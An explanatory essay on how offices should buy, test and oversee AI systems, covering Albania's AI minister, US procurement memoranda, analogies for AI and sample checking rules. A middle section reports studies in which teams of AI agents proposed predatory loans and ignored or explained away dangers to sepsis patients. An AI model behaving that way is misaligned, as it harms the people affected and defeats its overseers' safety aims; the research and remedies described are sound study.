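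Diella's title encourages people to see it as an official who can't take bribes, but the people around it still can. Someone could write a tender's technical requirements to suit one company, and an AI system that applied them perfectly would choose that company. Whoever runs the system could also change its instructions or delete its logs.

Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella, Albania's AI minister, of rigging tenders in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). By August 2026 they had charged the agency's director and deputy director but had not indicted anyone. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's own development. A government that uses an AI system in procurement has to vet the people who build and run it, as it would vet a human minister.

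Part of the plan could still be useful. Rama said the new system would collect information about each bidder from more than 40 public registers, so businesses would no longer have to gather the papers themselves. This is clerical work that a bidder could check. The government also has figures to measure progress against. By Rama's account, purchases without open competition fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year, and 23% of contracts in 2025 attracted only one bid. The fall to 2.4% can't be credited to Diella, because the new system doesn't exist yet.

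### What a buyer needs to ask

When employers hire someone, they can rely on a few hard interview questions, a reference and a trial period. A supplier's demonstration looks like an interview, but an AI system that answers a hard question may still fail an easy one. The buyer also needs to know things that nobody would ask an applicant:

| Question about an applicant | Question about an AI product | What to ask for |
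|---|---|---|
| Has this person done similar work well? | How often is this version wrong on our files? | A test on the buyer's own records, which the supplier has not seen |
| Will this person stay? | When can the supplier change the model? | Notice of changes, and time to repeat the test |
| Is this person careful? | Which files does it get wrong at full volume? | Error counts for each type of file |
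| Can this person explain a decision later? | What does the product record? | Logs of prompts, documents, actions and model versions |
| How much notice must this person give? | What can we keep if we leave? | Data, logs and settings in a format another product can use |

When one AI system does the work of many clerks, its average error rate can hide a concentration of errors in one type of file. Suppose 250 clerks each process 40 files a day and get 1% wrong, making 100 errors a day in total. An AI system that processes the same 10,000 files with an error rate of 0.5% makes only 50. But the clerks' errors are likely to be scattered, while all 50 of the system's errors might concern people paid by one employer whose payslips have an unusual layout. The buyer should therefore ask for results by type of file.

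US federal guidance covers much of this list. Memorandum M-25-22, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, has applied to most new federal AI purchases since about October 2025. It tells agencies to test products before buying them where practicable, and to secure the right to monitor performance during the contract. Suppliers should give notice before they add new AI features or components, and they may not use an agency's non-public data to train commercial models without its explicit consent. Agencies should also negotiate terms for moving their data and models elsewhere, to avoid depending on one supplier.

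These rules rightly treat AI as a purchase rather than a new employee, but they leave gaps that a contract has to close. A supplier might argue that retraining an existing model adds no new "feature", so the contract should require notice of any change to the model version. The memorandum also does not cover common commercial products that happen to contain AI, such as word processors, so an office could acquire a drafting assistant through a routine software update without anyone having chosen or tested it.

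A second memorandum, M-26-04 from December 2025, adds requirements for language models. Agencies must obtain basic documentation about the model and a way for users to report bad outputs. Models are supposed to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete. A buyer can measure this quality, which an employer might also look for in staff, by asking the model questions with no reliable answer and counting how often it guesses.

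### A safety lead for AI teams

Methods used for staff are more useful when an office runs several AI agents together. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks that set a business goal against an ethical one. The teams did better on the business goal and worse on the ethical one in all 12. In one task, a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans. A single agent declined to target the most profitable customers because that would be predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. A team using the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically.

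*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why this happens and which remedies help. In one experiment, agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27. Treating that many would raise the average cost per patient to at least $1,445, and the budget covered treatment for only 14.

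The researchers gave this job to one agent or to a team with a project manager and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and only about one and five points with two less capable models.

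Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. An agent responsible for one part of the program often didn't test the whole program. Agents in a group that found a danger to patients were more likely than a single agent to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job.

Managers know this problem from human teams, and the researchers tried several remedies that a manager might suggest. Having agents review one another's work didn't close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better, though unevenly on two models. The teams reliably returned to the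 single agent's level only when they had a safety lead and the project manager also wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

In this case, the comparison with staff revealed a real cause. A person or program that sees only one part of a job can miss a fault in the whole. The comparison was less useful for choosing a remedy. A manager could reasonably have chosen peer review or a group chat, so the researchers had to test both.

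The results come from simulated tasks and one company's models, and newer versions have replaced some of those models. The researchers also measured success by how close a team came to a single agent, and a single agent can make bad decisions too. The most useful finding for a buyer may be that Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent of the five models on one task and the smallest on another. A supplier's test of one agent is therefore a poor guide to how a team of them will behave, and the buyer should test the team in the arrangement it plans to use. The safety lead in these experiments was another AI agent, so an office that appoints an AI safety lead still needs a human sponsor to answer for the team's work.

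## Other comparisons, and rules written without one

An official who stops comparing an AI system with an employee will probably compare it with something else. In *AI is Like…*, Maas (2023) collected 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, an alien, a weapon and the new electricity. Maas argues that an analogy can't strictly be wrong, but it may suit one purpose and not another because it draws attention to some features of the technology and away from others. For an office that has to check an AI system's work and decide who answers for it, the main alternatives to the employee analogy are a product, an animal, a company and an autopilot.

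### Products and tools

Comparing an AI system with a product directs attention to its maker. Buyers know that a product needs testing, comes in versions and may be recalled. But Maas warns that product safety rules can miss risks that arise during development. They also deal poorly with harm to the rights of people who aren't consumers of the system, such as a benefits claimant whom it wrongly flags for fraud.

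A regulator also has to choose the right product for comparison. In *Robots as Legal Metaphors*, Calo (2017) describes how the FDA compared surgical robots with laparoscopic surgery, in which surgeons work through small cuts with long instruments. The comparison sped up approval, but later incident reports indicated that the robots could go wrong in ways that laparoscopic surgery generally doesn't.

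Neil Richards, a law professor, and William Smart, a roboticist, want courts to treat robots as tools, much as a magistrate judge later called chatbots "tools, not persons". The "Android Fallacy" is their name for the mistake of treating a robot differently merely because it resembles a person. Herbert Burkert, who reviewed their paper for Jotwell, explains that the more a robot seems to behave like a person, the more people may credit it with free will, and the less responsibility they will assign to its designers. Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, in which one group divided work better when the AI was an unnamed "black box", gives some support to the advice to treat robots as tools.

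In Open Rights Group's *A really fancy hammer with a gun*, Smart prefers to think of a robot as "a really, really fancy hammer". The article explains why such a tool can seem to have a will of its own. The robot's sensors may register a half-degree temperature change that people don't notice, so it responds differently in what looks to them like the same situation.

Calo agrees that robots have no will but thinks judges have an outdated idea of them. He searched summaries of American court decisions for the word "robot" in cases that didn't involve robots, and found that judges almost always meant a person without discretion. In 1950, for example, a Missouri court considered the case of a girl who had crashed a Jeep while her date told her which way to turn. The court reasoned that she had controlled the Jeep as a robot would, so any negligence was his.

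A judge who thinks of an AI system as a tool will look for the person who gave the order, but sometimes nobody gave one. Calo imagines a car whose makers programmed it to experiment with ways to save energy. It starts its own engine in a closed garage to recharge the battery, and the fumes kill its owner. Comparing the car with a hammer doesn't help a court decide whether the makers should have foreseen the death.

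### Animals

Kate Darling, a researcher at MIT, told Science Friday that people compare robots with humans without realising it, and that this is the wrong analogy. Darling (2022), in *The New Breed*, proposes comparing robots with animals instead. People have long worked with animals whose abilities differ from their own. A handler doesn't expect a sniffer dog to read the label on a suitcase, however good it is at finding explosives. An official who thought of an AI system in this way would be less likely to assume that tasks that are easy for people are also easy for the system.

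In the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks. The trainers used Soviet tanks, which ran on diesel, while German tanks ran on petrol. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (Crootof, 2018) recounts that on the battlefield, dogs sought out the familiar smell of the Soviet tanks. An office can make a similar mistake by testing an AI system on a supplier's tidy sample files and then giving it crumpled forms from the public.

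The animal comparison doesn't help officials guard against polished prose, because animals don't write. It also leaves out the maker, who can change an AI system in every office overnight. Darling herself blames "company decisions" for the harm that people attribute to robots, according to Times Higher Education's *The New Breed*. But an official who knew only the analogy wouldn't learn this, because no company controls a dog from a distance.

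### Companies and autopilots

The law can give rights and duties to something that isn't human, as it does with companies, but those rights and duties come as a set. Oxford Law Blogs' *Robots' Legal Personality* (2017) points out that if the law held a self-driving car liable for an accident, it might also have to let the car own property and make contracts. A company can already do both, and it has directors who manage its money.

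Judges also make this comparison in the other direction. Calo found that American courts call a company "robotic" when one person controls it completely. In cases about Ponzi schemes, frauds that pay earlier investors with later investors' money, courts treated the companies as the organiser's tools. Once the organiser lost control of them, they could sue him. Similarly, finding out who controls an AI system is more useful to a victim than debating whether the system deserves legal rights.

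Of the four comparisons, the autopilot one best explains what happens to the human. A person who only monitors a machine gets less practice at doing the job, as Elish argued about the pilots of Air France Flight 447. Staff who approve AI drafts all day may also become worse at writing their own. But an autopilot has a narrow task, such as holding a set altitude, and pilots can check it against their instruments. It also normally warns them when it disconnects, whereas a language model may keep writing fluently about a subject where it is unreliable.

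Comparing a system with an autopilot also does not ensure that anyone examines the machine. In Ferguson v. Bombardier, a case about a plane crash, the court held the airline responsible because it had loaded the plane improperly, and so avoided deciding whether the autopilot was at fault. Calo considers the autopilot the more obvious cause.

### Choosing a comparison to get an answer

Crootof shows that the choice of comparison can determine whether an autonomous weapon, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, is lawful. The law of war requires armed forces to distinguish between lawful targets and civilians. If the law treats the machine as a weapon, it is lawful as long as a commander can use it in a way that respects this distinction. If the law treats it as a combatant, it must be able to make the distinction itself. Crootof wrote in 2018 that such machines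 couldn't do this, which would make them unlawful as combatants.

Both sides in the debate over banning autonomous weapons compare them sometimes with soldiers and sometimes with other weapons. Supporters of a ban compare them with soldiers when arguing that robots can't show mercy, and with other weapons when arguing that states can ban them, as they banned blinding lasers. Opponents compare them with weapons that an army can use lawfully, but also with soldiers who never get tired or want revenge. A software supplier could likewise compare its product with a skilled employee in the sales pitch and with a simple tool in the contract's liability clause.

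Crootof also considers child soldiers, who can act independently but may be too young for a court to convict. The comparison fails because the law bans the use of child soldiers to protect the children, and a machine needs no such protection. Animals are in many ways the closest match, but the law of war has almost no rules about animals for lawyers to borrow.

Crootof accepts some analogies. A self-driving truck can reasonably count as a vehicle when a court applies the speed limit, and as a driver or employee when it decides who pays for a crash. Where no comparison fits, Crootof wants new rules on training, legal review and accountability for accidents. Charlie Dunlap, a former US Air Force lawyer whom Crootof cites, argues that governments should strictly enforce the existing law of war instead of writing special rules for each technology.

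Applied to AI in offices, Dunlap's argument works well for rules that specify a result. The ban on false citations needs no update, because it applies regardless of who or what wrote the brief. His argument is weaker for rules that depend on the worker being human, such as checking less after six months of good work.

### Using one comparison to correct another

Teachers have a similar problem with analogies, and some researchers have studied how to fix it. In *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988) examined mistakes that medical students made about the heart and blood vessels. Students often learn about blood flow by comparing it with household plumbing. In a rigid pipe, resistance is the main thing that opposes flow, and it depends largely on the pipe's width. Blood also meets opposition because the vessels stretch and the heart has to accelerate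 the blood with every beat. Many students ignored these two effects or explained them as kinds of resistance.

The students knew that blood vessels aren't rigid, but they kept conclusions that are true only of rigid pipes. In the same way, a judge can know that an AI system isn't a person and still read its memo as if the writer would be embarrassed by a mistake. Reminding the judge that "it's only software" doesn't address this error, because the judge already knows that.

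Spiro and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to warn learners exactly where the analogy fails, though they also report that misconceptions persisted even when teachers and textbooks stressed an analogy's limits, so a warning may not be enough. The second is to add further analogies, each chosen to correct a particular fault in an earlier one. An official could start by comparing the AI system to a trainee, to establish that someone must check its work. The official could then compare it to a search engine, to correct the idea that a confident citation deserves trust; to a product, to introduce version changes; and to an autopilot, to explain why reviewers lose concentration.

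The evidence for the second remedy is thin. Spiro and colleagues found the misconceptions by asking medical students open-ended questions, but their report omits the detailed methods and results. Their example of using several analogies, about muscle fibres, explains the method but doesn't show that students learn more from it. They also acknowledge that several analogies are harder to keep in mind than one. An official with four comparisons can also pick whichever gives the most convenient answer, as both sides do in the debate about weapons.

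Stronger evidence supports a different exercise, comparing two examples of the same principle. In 1999 Jeffrey Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Dedre Gentner gave management students two negotiation cases that used the same strategy. Students who compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy in a later negotiation as students who studied the cases separately. A 2013 review by Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn pooled 57 experiments on comparing cases and found an average benefit of about half a standard deviation, which would move an average student ahead of roughly two-thirds of those taught in other ways.

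Those experiments mostly tested whether people learn what two cases have in common, but an official also needs to know where a comparison fails. A trainer could still use the method by having officials compare two AI failures instead of comparing AI with an intern. Someone who compared the invented cases in *Mata* with those in *Lacey* might notice that in both, a lawyer used AI for research and passed the results to another lawyer, who didn't check them.

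Listing the differences between an AI system and an intern is a sensible precaution, but the list has to be accurate. In Minervino and Oberholzer's experiment, writing out what an analogy implied helped students remember where each idea came from, but didn't make them more sceptical of it. Gray and Holyoak (2021) think that comparing a cell to a restaurant kitchen is valuable in the classroom, even though kitchens don't reproduce by splitting in two, if the instructor recognises the comparison's shortcomings. A biology teacher knows how cells work, but a manager who tells staff to treat AI like an intern may not know how a language model works, and so may not know which differences to list.

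### Rewriting one instruction

An office could instead write its rules without a comparison. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025) mentions work by Inie, Zukerman and Bender that identifies eight kinds of human-like description and advises writers on how to avoid them. Removing human-like words is not enough, however, because a policy that calls the system "software" throughout could still let staff stop checking it after a year of good results.

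Abstract phrases can be too vague to apply. Many people who want to regulate autonomous weapons call for "meaningful human control". In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook considers that standard useless, and possibly harmful, unless someone explains what it requires in practice. Cook proposes a test based on time, geography and discernment. "Appropriate human oversight" of an office's AI system is just as vague, because a manager could claim to provide it by signing a form.

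Suppose a council's legal department tells its staff to "supervise the AI as you would an intern". It could replace that instruction with four rules:

1. Before a document leaves the office, the person who signs it opens every authority it cites in an independent database and confirms that the authority supports the statement. For batches of records too large to check in full, staff check a random sample against the original files.
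2. Before staff use an AI system for a new kind of task, the office tests it on at least 300 of its own past records, easy ones included, and lists the errors by type of record.
3. The office records which model version and settings each system uses. When either changes, it repeats the test before relying on the earlier results.
4. One named employee decides which tasks each system may do, has time to review its errors, and can switch it off.

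The rule on sources doesn't mention AI because a rule that applied only to known AI work wouldn't have caught the errors in Judge Neals's chambers, where an intern used ChatGPT without permission. It also requires the person who signs to do the reading, which would have prevented the confusion in Del Biaggio, where the lawyer and the paralegal each left the checking to the other.

Finding no errors in 300 random records suggests an error rate below 1%. The test includes easy records because a supervisor used to interns might leave them out. The rule on versions has no equivalent for interns, who don't change as abruptly as a system can when it is updated. The last rule gives the responsible employee time and authority as well as a title, so that the office can't simply blame whoever approved the output.

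Comparisons can still help an official write such rules. Thinking about products might suggest the rule on versions, and thinking about a dog's handler might suggest the rule on the named employee. But once the rules are written, staff can follow them without agreeing on what an AI system is like.

### What the longer version costs

The four rules run to almost 130 words, while the original instruction had eight. A clerk with a deadline in ten minutes will remember the intern comparison but may forget the rule about versions. Maas describes analogies as quick, relatable and memorable, and notes that they help people with little time or expertise grasp a new technology.

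Detailed rules can also become outdated. Maas gives the example of American export controls in the 1990s, which set limits on "high-performance computers" without allowing for progress in the technology. By 1999 Apple was selling a desktop computer fast enough to fall under the controls. Detailed rules can leave loopholes too. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union developed a system that could bring a warhead down before it completed an orbit, so strictly speaking it was never "in orbit".

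The council's third rule already has a gap of this kind, because it doesn't cover the notes an AI agent stores. The office would have to amend it, and again for the next feature suppliers add. The rule on sources should last much longer, because it describes what the reader must do rather than how the software works.

A comparison can also help when no rule applies. In *Use of Analogy in Learning Scientific Concepts*, Donnelly and McDaniel ran four experiments in which people learned scientific ideas from either a literal explanation or an analogy. Those given the literal explanation did better on questions about basic details, while those given the analogy did better on questions that required inferences. Suppose a supplier offers an AI agent that needs access to every employee's email. The four rules don't cover whether to agree, but an official who asks "Would I give an intern that access?"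 will probably refuse, which is a sensible first answer.

Calo offers another defence of plain comparisons, based on the legal scholar James Boyd White's idea of "justice as translation". Judges write for the parties and the public as well as for lawyers, and a familiar image can help those readers follow a decision. A claimant who learns that a council must check its AI system's work "just as it would check a new clerk's" understands what went wrong. But Calo warns that a vivid image can hide weak reasoning, so the judge must still give the legal reason separately.

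These are good reasons to keep the intern comparison in training sessions and public explanations, and an office with no time to test anything is better off with the comparison than with no instruction. They are weaker reasons to use it to decide how much to check, because there it leads to wrong answers that look like common sense. An office can also shorten the rules without using the comparison. A card beside the screen could read "Open the source. Test it on our files. Test again when it changes. Know who can switch it off." To find out whether the card works better, an office could give it to half its staff and the intern comparison to the other half, plant the same errors in both groups' files, and count how many each group misses.
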